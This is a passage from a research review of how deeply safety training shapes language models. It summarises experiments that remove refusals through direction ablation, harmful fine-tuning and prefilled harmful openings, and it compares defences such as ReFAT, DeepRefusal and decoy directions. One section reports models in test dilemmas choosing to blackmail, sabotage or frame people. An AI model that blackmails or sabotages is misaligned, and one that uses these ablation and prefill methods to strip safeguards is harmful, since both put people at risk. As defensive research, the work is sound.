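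The OLMo models are the best evidence that protecting particular layers can work. They kept refusing when the team froze all but their last layers, and they kept more of their refusals than when the team froze the same number of layers at the end instead. It is unknown why they differ from the other four.

Even in the OLMo models, a defender can't protect refusal by freezing only a band of middle layers. When the team allowed only the first four layers to change, refusal fell to 32% or less in all six models, and at least half of the replies were unsafe. In the larger OLMo model, changing four layers near the input could undo refusal, which changing four near the output couldn't do, so a defence would have to cover the early layers as well as the middle.

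### Repairing the damage instead

Knowing where the damage is might help repair a model even if it doesn't help protect it. One simple repair adds the original refusal direction back to the activations. In Llama, the best version of this repair restored refusal to only 37%. In Qwen it restored refusal to 98%, but the model then also refused 66% of harmless requests, all of which the original had answered.

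Replacing all the activations at one layer worked much better, and the team tested how much of the resulting recovery a single direction could reproduce. In Llama and Yi, the strongest direction in the difference between clean and damaged activations reproduced at most 39% of the recovery. In OLMo 2 13B, the corresponding direction reproduced 89% to 100%. Harmful fine-tuning can therefore disrupt refusal along roughly one direction in one model and along several in another, even when both end up refusing almost nothing.

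The researchers also tried to repair the weights by removing the two strongest directions from the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix. After short fine-tuning of the attention parts alone, this restored refusal to between 76% and 100% in four models, while removing two random directions never restored it above 26%. But in Llama, the repair recovered much less refusal after longer training that also changed the MLP parts, and after fine-tuning designed to defeat the repair, the repaired model refused nothing.

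*SLDR* (2026) repairs a model after harmful fine-tuning by training a small addition to selected layers and switching it on only when a request's activations look harmful. This can work even if the original refusal mechanism is gone, as long as harmful requests are still recognisable from the damaged model's activations.

### What the damaged models still distinguish

Lee and colleagues tested whether harmful prompts were still recognisable by training a linear classifier, or probe, to separate them from harmless ones using the original model's activations. They then applied the probe unchanged to the damaged model. After 100 harmful examples, its AUROC, the measure Llorente-Saguer used, was between 0.750 and 0.995 across four layers in each of the six models. A classifier that used only the words of the prompts scored about 0.84, and the probe beat it in 67 of 72 comparisons.

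AUROC depends only on the order of the probe's scores, so it can stay high even if fine-tuning lowers every score by the same amount. But the probe labels a prompt harmful only if its score is above a threshold. With the original threshold, the probe's accuracy was 60% or less in 49 of the 72 comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Fine-tuning had shifted the scores so far that many harmful and harmless prompts fell on the same side of the threshold.

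Resetting the threshold with harmless prompts helped in many cases but made some worse. It raised average accuracy from 60% to 71% in a stricter test on Llama with entirely new prompts. A model could stop refusing in the same way if its later layers respond only to a signal above some level, but the experiment did not test this.

Most of the separation that survives fine-tuning comes from pretraining, as Llorente-Saguer also found in smaller models, so it isn't evidence that safety training has survived. The team checked this by training new probes on three base models. The probes had AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the corresponding chat models.

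### Why removing one direction doesn't test necessity

Probes also cause problems for experiments that ablate a direction to test whether a model needs the information it carries. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) argues that the change in performance after ablating a direction found with a probe doesn't settle this, because the information may still be in place. Researchers often take a large drop as evidence that the model needs the information and no drop as evidence that it doesn't.

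Suppose a model's activation stores the same yes-or-no value $y$ twice, as

$$h = (y, y)$$

and the probe reads the first coordinate. Ablating that coordinate leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can read $y$ from the second coordinate. If the model's later layers use the first coordinate, performance collapses even though the information survives. If they use the second, performance doesn't change even though the model may depend entirely on knowing $y$.

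Jiang tested this in small models trained on artificial tasks, such as deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. After ablating one direction, a newly trained probe performed within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 cases. On two of the three tasks, the ablation lowered the models' performance by at most 4.9%, which may mean that they hardly needed the information.

Jiang then removed one direction after another, training a new probe each time, until the probe could only guess or the experiment reached its limit of 100 directions. Removing all of these directions reduced the models' above-chance accuracy by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 4%. The models had needed the information, but the first test didn't show this because it left so many copies. In one run, however, a model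 still solved the task after no linear probe could recover the information.

These models did not refuse anything, but the argument also applies to refusal edits. If a model such as Mistral-Large keeps refusing after researchers ablate one direction, it may still depend on the information in that direction, because copies of that information may remain elsewhere in the model. A model that stops refusing after the edit depended on that direction to refuse, but it may still recognise harm.

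The number of copies has to be measured in each case. After Llorente-Saguer removed the harm direction, little information about harm could be recovered with a new direction, so this information was evidently less redundant in those models than the information in most of Jiang's.

Jiang also found that the layer where a probe works best can be far from the layer where ablating the probe's direction does the most damage. In a 24-layer model trained to count nested brackets, the probe was most accurate at layer 22, but ablation lowered performance most at layer 9. A researcher who edits only the layers that best separate harmful from harmless requests could therefore miss the layers where the same edit would have the largest effect, and overestimate how many layers need editing.

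## Do other measures of depth give the same answer?

The share of layers edited depends on which layers researchers choose, and transition depth changes with the amount of harmful training data, so neither measure gives a model one fixed depth. Researchers have also measured depth by how far alignment extends into the generated answer, by how many directions an edit must remove, by the geometry of the model's activations, and by how well training carries over to unfamiliar situations.

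### Token depth

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call alignment shallow if it mainly changes a model's probabilities for the first few tokens of its answer. They took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer from another model, and compared an aligned model with its base version at every position $k$ of the answer:

$$D_k = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

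$x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before position $k$, and $\pi$ is a model's probabilities for the next token. The KL divergence is zero where the two models agree. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later in both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B.

Training can take this shortcut because the probability of a harmful answer $h$ is a product:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

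Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.5 and then completes it with probability 0.9. If training lowers the probability of starting to 0.001 but doesn't change the probability of completing, the model almost never gives the harmful answer. But if someone supplies the first token, the model still completes the answer with probability 0.9. Ordinary training does little to lower this probability. People who write example answers don't start complying and then refuse, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening for reinforcement learning to penalise.

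Two experiments showed how much the opening of an answer matters. Base Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers began its answers with an apology and the start of a refusal. The chat version almost never gave harmful answers by itself, but did so for 42% of requests when they began its answer with the first five tokens of a harmful one. Using the first 40 tokens raised this to 57%, so the first five had most of the effect.

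Qi and colleagues then trained the chat model on 256 harmful requests, using answers that often began with up to 100 tokens of harmful text before switching to a refusal. The trained model diverged more from the base model at later token positions, and its rate of harmful answers after a supplied 40-token opening fell from 57% to 4.5%. Attacks that optimise a prompt's wording without supplying an opening also succeeded about half as often on the same requests (18% instead of 37%). This is good evidence that token depth affects a model's robustness as well as describing its outputs.

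The model with greater token depth lost less safety than the original when fine-tuned on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo its refusals.

In a different approach, the researchers added a penalty to fine-tuning for changing the model's probabilities for the first five tokens. After training on 100 harmful examples, the rate of harmful answers rose to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. In other models, freezing layers had preserved almost no explicit refusals after training on the same number of examples. The penalty applies to the model's output, so training can't avoid it by changing other layers. But it only helps if whoever runs the fine-tuning agrees to use it.

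Preference training can extend token depth too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared staged training with standard DPO in three models, measuring how strongly each suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with staged training. Two models can therefore both refuse at the first token but differ greatly in how strongly they suppress a harmful answer that has already begun.

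### Refusing in the middle of an answer

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested much longer openings on newer models. They collected harmful answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens, gave each model the beginning of one, and searched its next 50 tokens for a refusal. On one benchmark, a 25-token opening cut the refusal rate from nearly 100% to below 10%, even in OpenAI's gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 withstood longer openings, but it refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

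The researchers could bring refusals back by inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B stopped after a 500-token harmful opening, as a range across four benchmarks.

| Condition | Refused or stopped |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0–1% |
| Model trained to recover from harmful openings, as Qi and colleagues proposed | 47–61% |
| Original model with the marker inserted | 79–94% |
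| Original model with a probe reading its activations at the marker | 99.7–100% |

Zhang and colleagues describe this as unlocking an alignment that the model already has at any depth. The results fit equally well with a more modest reading, that inserting the marker puts the model back at the start of an answer, at token depth zero. In training, the marker always comes just before a new answer, which is where refusals occur. Zhao, Huang and colleagues had also found that refusal seems to form at the fixed tokens after a request. The original Gemma model still almost never refuses 500 tokens into an answer unless something prompts it to start again.

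The last row of the table counts a classifier's decisions to stop the model, not refusals written by the model. The classifier is a linear probe trained on harmful and harmless text, and it was more than 99.5% accurate at the inserted marker in several model families. Probes at the last token of the answer itself did consistently worse. After 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, the classifier detected over 99% of harmful answers with 100-token openings. After harmful fine-tuning, it detected about 90% in Gemma 2 9B and nearly all in Llama 2 7B.

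Information about harm lasts much longer than the tendency to refuse, both as the model writes its answer and as it is trained further. It is doubtful that this information counts as alignment, because base models can also separate harmful from harmless prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested only post-trained models, so they can't rule out that their probe detects something learned in pretraining.

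### Counting the directions that alignment changes

If alignment changes a model's activations along many directions, it might seem deeper than if it changes only one. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, compared three aligned models with their base versions on 200 harmful requests. For each request $x_i$, the change is the difference between the two models' activations at the last token, and the matrix $M$ collects all the changes:

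$$M = \big[\,h_{\text{aligned}}(x_1) - h_{\text{base}}(x_1), \;\dots,\; h_{\text{aligned}}(x_n) - h_{\text{base}}(x_n)\,\big]$$

The effective rank is the smallest number of directions that together account for 95% of the total squared change:

$$\text{rank}_{0.05}(M) = \min\Big\{k : \sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2 \ge 0.95 \sum_i \sigma_i^2\Big\}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the size of the change along the $i$-th strongest direction. If the squared sizes were 90, 6 and 4, the first direction would cover 90% and the first two 96%, so the effective rank would be 2.

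A chat model normally receives each request inside a template that marks the user's and assistant's turns, while its base version receives plain text. If $M$ is computed from these different inputs, it includes the effect of the template as well as the effect of alignment, which can make alignment look more complex than it is. When Nakamura gave both versions the same template, the average effective rank across layers fell from about 46 to 12 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 34 to 17 in Gemma 2 9B and from 34 to 16 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

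Even the corrected figures are weak evidence about safety. Most of the measured change is an average shift that harmful and harmless prompts share, and contrasts unrelated to safety, such as English versus French text, also gave low effective ranks, only two to three times as high as those for the safety contrast.

### How many directions must an edit remove?

Nakamura therefore also tested the directions by removing them from the activations in a band of middle layers. In Gemma, removing only the strongest direction ended nearly all refusals. The other two models kept refusing for longer.

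| Directions removed | Refusal rate, Qwen 2.5 7B | Refusal rate, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 97% |
| 1 | 92% | 85% |
| 3 | 54% | 80% |
| 5 | 24% | 92% |
| 10 | 6% | 66% |
| 20 | 1% | 10% |
| 50 | 1% | 3% |

Removing 20 random directions from Llama left it refusing 87% of the time, so the choice of directions matters. When Nakamura removed the 20 strongest directions from a wider band of layers, Llama stopped refusing altogether. The number of directions needed therefore depends on how many layers the edit covers, and varying only one of the two can't show how widely refusal is spread through a model.

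The strongest directions weren't always the ones that mattered for refusal. In Llama, removing only the second-strongest left refusal at 99%, and removing five directions left more refusals than removing three. Effective rank was an even worse guide to how many directions had to be removed. It was highest in Gemma, which needed the fewest, and lowest in Llama, which needed the most. With three models, two rankings would be exactly reversed by chance one time in six, so this doesn't show that the quantities are inversely related, but it gives no reason to use one in place of the other.

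Twenty directions is probably an overestimate for Llama. Wollschläger and colleagues removed just one difference-of-means direction from Llama 3 8B, a closely related model, and it then complied with most harmful requests. The directions in Nakamura's test came from everything that alignment had changed, including the shift shared with harmless prompts. Subtracting that shift gave a leading direction much closer to the usual refusal direction (a cosine similarity of 0.77 in Llama instead of 0.34), but the removal tests didn't use this version.

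Nakamura also tested whether a higher effective rank makes a safety rule harder to remove, using a small network with 128 units in each hidden layer. The network learned a yes-or-no task with the restriction that it had to answer 0 whenever the first three of its 20 inputs were all above 1. Nakamura varied the strength of an extra training term that spread the change over more directions.

| Strength of the extra term | Effective rank, as a share of 128 | Follows the rule before removal | After removing 40 directions | After removing 80 directions |
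|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 96% | 26% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 40% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 40% | 78% | 100% | 68% |
| 50 | 40% | 71% | 10% | 14% |

The last three networks have the same effective rank, yet one kept following the rule after losing 80 directions and another failed after losing 40. A developer couldn't make alignment robust just by training for a higher rank.

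The robust networks may be less robust than they look, because two of them followed the rule more often after the removal than before it. The published scores cover only inputs where 0 was the right answer, so a badly damaged network that answered 0 to everything would also score 100%. The brittle network still shows that high rank doesn't guarantee robustness.

### Do larger models need more directions removed?

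*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3. The method trains a classifier to separate harmful from harmless prompts, finds the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest, and removes them from the weights of selected layers. The table shows how often a judge model scored the edited models' responses as harmful help. The second column is for a single difference-of-means direction.

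| Model | No edit | Difference of means | One direction, new method | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 80% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 51% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 7% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Removing one direction made the smallest model comply with most requests. It took three to make the 8B model comply with more than half, and removing five had little effect on the 14B model. Removing up to ten random directions didn't change the refusal rate in the 8B and 14B models.

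Winninger concludes that larger models store refusal in several dimensions. This is plausible, since Wollschläger and colleagues also found that larger Qwen models seemed to support more refusal directions, but two problems with Winninger's method could also explain the result. The harmless prompts covered the same topics as the harmful ones, and matching topics this way in Petrov's experiment produced a direction that didn't work at all. Winninger also chose which layers to edit by how well the classifier separated prompts there, and Jiang has shown that such layers can be far from those where removal has the most effect. If either problem is worse in larger models, those models would seem to need more directions than they do.

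Another problem with the 14B result is that the model's score on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, fell after the edit for reasons Winninger couldn't explain. A reply counted as harmful only if it contained harmful information, so damage to the model could reduce the number of replies counted as harmful even where the model no longer refused.

The extra directions also failed the reverse test, in which a direction is added instead of removed. Adding the first direction made Qwen3 8B refuse harmless requests. Adding the second caused some refusals but soon turned the output into nonsense, and adding the third, fourth or fifth had no clear effect. The extra directions may carry refusal only in combination with the first, or removing them may help the model comply in some other way.

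### Predicting fragility from activations

All these tests change a model or its input to see when refusal fails. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Skin-Deep*, tried to predict this from the activations of an unmodified model. (They are a different team from the one that froze layers.) At each layer, they looked for the direction $v_\ell$ along which activations vary much more in the chat model than in its base version. They then computed a fragility score:

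$$\text{GFS} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\ell}{L}\,|d_\ell|\,\big(1 - |\cos(v_\ell, r_\ell)|\big)$$

Here $d_\ell$ measures how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie along $v_\ell$, relative to the spread within each group, and $r_\ell$ is the usual refusal direction. The factor $\ell/L$ gives later layers more weight. A high score is meant to indicate fragile alignment. A model scores high when it separates the prompts strongly, in late layers, along directions unlike the refusal direction. The score is a sum over layers, so a model can also score higher just because it has more of them.

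The four highest-scoring models out of 16 were all trained with DPO, which seems to fit Hadetskyi and colleagues' finding that such models lose the most refusal. But three of the four are versions of Mistral 7B, and one is Zephyr, which its developers didn't train specifically for safety. The scores may partly reflect the shared base model, or how little safety training these models had.

The researchers tested the prediction by fine-tuning seven models on up to 200 harmless examples. Five of the models were safe before fine-tuning, meaning they complied with at most 10% of harmful requests.

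| Model | Fragility score | Complied before | After 5 examples | After 10 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 2.285 | 4% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1.899 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.670 | 0% | 4% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 1.468 | 4% | 2% | 94% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.315 | 2% | 0% | 100% | 68% |

Gemma had the lowest score and was the only model that didn't comply with every harmful request after 200 examples. This is the main evidence for the score, but it is weak, because the one exception among five models would have the lowest score one time in five even if the score had no predictive value. Gemma had also complied fully after 10, 25, 50, 100 and 150 examples, so its partial recovery at 200 may reflect that training run more than its alignment, although the recovery appeared in all three repetitions. The results after five examples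 offer some further support, since Tulu had the highest score and failed first, but Qwen 2.5 14B had the second-highest score and didn't fail.

The fine-tuning results are unusually severe. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on three harmless tasks raised the rate of harmful answers to at most 23% in Llama 2 and 3% in Gemma 7B. The models, data and training settings all differed, so a score that predicts the effects of one kind of harmless fine-tuning might not predict those of another.

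### How far training carries over

All these measures concern how a model refuses harmful requests. Alignment could also be deep in the sense that what a model learns in one kind of situation shapes how it acts in others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), mostly by further training an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. Their tests put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime to reach a goal.

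Training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses in which the assistant also discussed its ethics and values lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of such responses lowered it to about 1%.

The researchers reached the same 1% with very different data, conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. This took 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the dilemmas that resembled the test. The advice data also produced the best overall result on a separate automated audit of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour on held-out parts of such audits.

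Training that produces a good score on the original test may therefore have changed the model broadly, or only in situations like the test. A refusal rate has the same weakness as a measure of depth. A model that refuses all 100 requests in a benchmark may have learned to avoid harm in general, or only to refuse requests that look like those.

Other results suggest that the form of the training data can limit where its effects appear. Nearly all of Claude 4's training against harmful behaviour consisted of chats without tools, while the test dilemmas required the model to use tools. Adding descriptions of tools to the training chats substantially reduced misbehaviour in the dilemmas, even though the model didn't need the tools to answer in those chats. The model also behaved worse when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, so some of its good behaviour seems to depend on the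 character it was trained to play.

How far a training method's effects extend also depends partly on the model's training before the chat stage. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why) and on stories about AIs behaving well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and improvements of this kind lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given the same alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values if they were first trained on documents describing different rules.

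Evidence on how often alignment training carries over to new settings is mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report that AI agents found training methods for ten problems, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks, and that the best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in longer conversations and in larger models. But in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes for an Anthropic team that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. These findings may differ because a well-defined failure with its own benchmark is probably easier to fix across settings than something as broad as character.

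None of this work measured how many layers or directions the changes involved. It is unknown whether training that carries over further is also harder to remove.

### How the measures rank the same models

No study has tested whether these measures agree with one another or with the edited share. The closest thing to a comparison comes from three models that both Nakamura and *Skin-Deep* examined.

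| Measure | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of the change from alignment | 17 | 16 | 12 |
| Directions removed from middle layers to end at least 90% of refusals | 1 | About 10 | 20 or more |
| *Skin-Deep* fragility score | 1.315 | 1.670 | 1.597 |
| Compliance after 200 harmless training examples | 68% | 100% | 100% |

Gemma has the deepest alignment of the three models by effective rank and by the fragility score, but the shallowest by the number of directions an edit must remove. The three differ little in token depth. Zhang and colleagues tested all of them and found that refusal collapsed under long harmful openings across the models in their study.

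The formula for the fragility score helps explain the disagreement over Gemma. The score falls when the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts lies close to the refusal direction, and the two are closest in Gemma. But directional ablation most easily defeats a model that relies heavily on one well-defined refusal direction, so the same property lowers Gemma's score and makes it vulnerable to this edit. *Skin-Deep* may still be right about harmless fine-tuning, which is a different threat, though Lee and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that the closeness of the two directions protects a model.

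Even a single measure can give very different results for the same model. After Nakamura removed one direction from a band of layers in Qwen 2.5 7B, the model still refused 92% of requests. When *Skin-Deep* removed the usual refusal direction at one layer, refusal fell from 86% to 68%. After Winninger edited the weights, also using one direction, the model gave harmful help with 62% to 77% of requests. Before any edit, Llama 3.1 8B refused 97% of harmful requests in Nakamura's tests but only 14% in those of *Skin-Deep*, perhaps because of differences in formatting or scoring. Because results for one model can differ this much between studies, it is risky to rank models using numbers from separate papers.

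The edited share and the number of directions do give the same answer for one pair of models. Hadetskyi and colleagues' edit removed far more refusals from Qwen3-8B than from Qwen3-14B, and Winninger also found the 14B model much harder to edit. But both studies used directional ablation with harmless prompts matched by topic, so a poor estimate of the refusal direction in the larger model could have produced both results.

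## Can refusal be made harder to remove, and is it then deeper?

Researchers have tried to protect refusal by changing how models word their refusals, by training models to refuse while their refusal direction is missing, and by hiding that direction from anyone who tries to estimate it. Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, so that it has less to reveal if it stops refusing. A successful defence doesn't necessarily make alignment deeper. An edit can fail because refusal depends on more of the model, or just because the edit removed the wrong direction.

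### Longer refusals

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that refusal is easy to remove because most refusals are short and alike. They trained three chat models on 4,289 harmful requests, each paired with an extended refusal made up of a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical reason for it. To keep the models useful, they added 5,711 ordinary requests with helpful answers.

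For each model, the researchers then ruled out refusal directions whose removal made the model incoherent, and ablated the most effective remaining direction from the weights. The table shows refusal rates before and after this edit, and the change in each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

| Model | Refusal, ordinary version | Refusal, extended version | MMLU change, ordinary | MMLU change, extended |
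|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% → 21% | 100% → 93% | −0.7 | −4.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93% → 15% | 100% → 91% | −1.6 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 94% → 14% | 100% → 97% | −1.3 | −5.2 |

The edit reduced refusal by at most 9.1 points in models with the extra training and by 78 to 80 points in models without it. In two of the three models, the edit also damaged general ability more after the extra training, which we would expect if refusal had become more entangled with the model's other processing.

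The refusal rates may be somewhat too high, because the judge model sorted replies into safe and unsafe. An edited model's reply that gave the neutral overview and then trailed off would probably count as a refusal. About 11% of the edited Llama model's replies were incoherent.

Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that extended refusals spread the safety signal over many dimensions. Their evidence is the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts at the last layer. The edit shrank this distance by 38% in the ordinary version of the smallest model but by only 13% in the extended-refusal version. However, the ordinary Llama model refused 21% of harmful requests after the edit, with a distance of 83, while the extended-refusal one refused all of them before any edit, with a smaller distance of 75. The distance therefore can't by itself explain why a model refuses.

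Labunets's experiment with chemistry questions better supports the idea of spreading. Training on refusals with more varied openings increased the number of directions behind refusal, and an overview of the topic naturally opens differently for each request. A simpler explanation is that the edit may have targeted the wrong moment, because the researchers estimated the direction from activations at the end of the prompt, while the extended models refuse partway through an answer. If so, refusal would have greater token depth without necessarily involving more layers or directions.

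### Training with the refusal direction removed

A more direct defence removes the refusal direction during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, call their version ReFAT. Its training loss is, in simplified form,

$$L = -\,p \log \pi(y^r \mid x^h, \text{direction removed}) - (1-p)\log \pi(y^r \mid x^h) - \log \pi(y^a \mid x^b)$$

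where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives a response, $y^r$ is a refusal of the harmful request $x^h$, and $y^a$ is a helpful answer to the harmless request $x^b$. The direction is missing for a share $p$ of the harmful requests. Training keeps changing the model's activations, so the researchers estimated the direction again every few steps.

They had reason to expect this to help against jailbreaks too. Four kinds of jailbreak prompt had shifted the models' activations away from the refusal direction, and restoring the missing component made the jailbreaks much less successful. Removing the direction during training therefore imitates many attacks at once, without having to run them.

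With the refusal direction removed, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 53.3% of requests before ReFAT training and 10.4% after it. The rate fell from 92.8% to 18.8% in Gemma 7B and from 85.6% to 21.1% in Mistral 7B. The trained Llama model gave harmful answers to 7.6% of requests without any intervention, so removing the direction added 2.8 percentage points.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, estimated the refusal direction only once, from the original model, and removed it at random layers and tokens during training. Their method, DeepRefusal, also starts some training answers with harmful text, as Qi and colleagues had done to increase token depth. After this training, Llama 3 8B complied with 0.2% of harmful requests when a newly estimated direction was removed, compared with 92.5% for the original model.

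Xie and colleagues also tried a variant that kept re-estimating the refusal direction, as ReFAT does. Removal still succeeded 75.8% of the time, and they found the re-estimated directions unstable. Their variant differed from ReFAT in other ways, so this isn't a failed replication. But Coalson and Hong (2026) left ReFAT out of their comparison in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* because they couldn't reliably reproduce its results.

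Coalson and Hong wanted a model that would keep refusing after losing any one of its refusal mechanisms. They trained each model in ten rounds. In every round, they found a direction whose removal ended refusal, added it to the directions from earlier rounds, removed all of these at once, and trained the model to refuse without them. Removing several directions works like removing one. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the directions found so far, then

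$$h' = h - QQ^\top h$$

has no component along any of them.

In Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions raised the rate of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. The team also trained a variant with only the newest direction removed in each round. This variant also learned several directions that could trigger refusal, but removing all ten raised its rate of harmful answers to 97%. So a model can have many refusal directions and still depend on them jointly to refuse, as the earlier work on concept cones suggested.

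This is some of the best evidence that training can change how refusal works inside a model. But the final round had trained the model to refuse without exactly these ten directions, so removing a direction estimated from the finished model is a harder test. The last five directions were also almost inactive on harmful prompts. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may have taught the model to refuse in a nonlinear way, which a search for directions would miss.

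### Hidden, moved or spread?

Xie and colleagues ran two tests that help show how a defence has changed refusal. In one test they removed the original model's refusal direction from the protected model, and in the other they removed a direction estimated from the protected model itself. Besides DeepRefusal, they tested circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to divert the activations behind harmful answers, so that it tends to produce nonsense instead. The table shows how often each removal led to harmful answers.

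| Model | Defence | Original direction removed | New direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 92.5% | – |
| | Circuit breakers | 48.0% | 1.2% |
| | DeepRefusal | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 90.4% | – |
| | Circuit breakers | 7.9% | 66.0% |
| | DeepRefusal | 0.0% | 36.9% |
| Gemma 7B | None | 78.9% | – |
| | Circuit breakers | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| | DeepRefusal | 1.3% | 0.0% |

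In Llama 3 with circuit breakers, removing the refusal direction estimated from the defended model almost never stopped it refusing, but removing the original model's direction still did about half the time. The defence had partly hidden the direction, since the model still relied on it but the usual estimate no longer found it.

Llama 2 shows the opposite pattern. After DeepRefusal, removing the original direction had no effect, but removing a new one succeeded 36.9% of the time. Some of the refusal had evidently moved to a direction that the training hadn't covered. Xie and colleagues report that DeepRefusal cuts attack success by about 95% across models and attacks, but the reduction here was only 59%.

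In Llama 3 and Gemma, neither removal worked after DeepRefusal. Refusal may have spread over several directions, or it may have moved to a single direction that the difference of means estimates badly. Only a test with several directions or another kind of edit could distinguish these explanations. Young cites a study by Lan and colleagues (2026) in which adversarial safety training moved refusal to an earlier layer of a seven-billion-parameter model, where it still used only a few dimensions.

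### Decoy directions

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, hid the refusal direction on purpose. Their method leaves nearly all of the model's weights alone, including those that produce refusal, and rewires a small number of MLP neurons that had little effect on the output. Each rewired neuron reads how far an activation extends along the refusal direction and then writes a signal along a decoy direction at right angles to it. The size of this signal is proportional to

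$$a^2\,\sigma(\beta a)$$

where $a$ is the activation's component along the refusal direction, $\beta$ is a positive constant, and $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1 as its input increases. The signal is therefore close to zero when $a$ is well below zero and grows with the square of $a$ when $a$ is large.

In the toy example from earlier, the harmless average has a component of 1.4 along the refusal direction and the harmful average has one of 6.4. Squaring makes the decoy signal at least 21 times as large for the harmful average. Suppose this adds a difference of 20 along the decoy direction to the original difference of 5 along the refusal direction. The difference of means now has length $\sqrt{5^2 + 20^2} \approx 20.6$, and its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is

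$$\frac{5}{20.6} \approx 0.24$$

Estimating the direction in the usual way would give a vector that points mostly along the decoy. Muhamed and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which also covers edits that remove several directions.

Tilting the estimate isn't enough to protect a model, however. With random decoy directions in Llama 3 8B, ablation still produced harmful answers 72.3% of the time, compared with 85.1% without a defence. The rate fell to 1.8% only after the researchers optimised the decoys, partly by simulating ablation and adjusting them until ablation barely changed the model's output. The method also brought the rate below 10% in five other model families, and one optimisation run took about two minutes on a single graphics processor.

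The team also used an automated tool that edits weights and searches for good settings. Its best result in 200 attempts was harmful answers to 88.7% of requests on the undefended model and 18% on the defended one. A more persistent attacker, who re-estimated the direction after each removal, reached 65% against a version with more varied decoys.

Hiding refusal better from simple edits means hiding it less well from broader ones. If the decoy signals have a fixed total strength $B$ and the defender divides it equally among $k$ directions, each direction gets at most $B/\sqrt{k}$. Concentrating the strength protects best against the removal of one direction but leaves the model open to edits that remove more. With one kind of decoy, removing a single direction succeeded 4% of the time, and removing 16 succeeded 39%.

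This defence is the clearest case of making refusal harder to remove without making alignment deeper. Refusal still works in the same layers and along the same direction, but a standard edit fails to remove it. Someone who measured what share of the protected model's layers had to be edited to remove refusal could wrongly conclude that it had spread over far more layers. Muhamed and colleagues state that the defence also assumes attackers can't get the original model. If a version without decoys is already public, an attacker could edit that one instead.

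### The same defences against another edit

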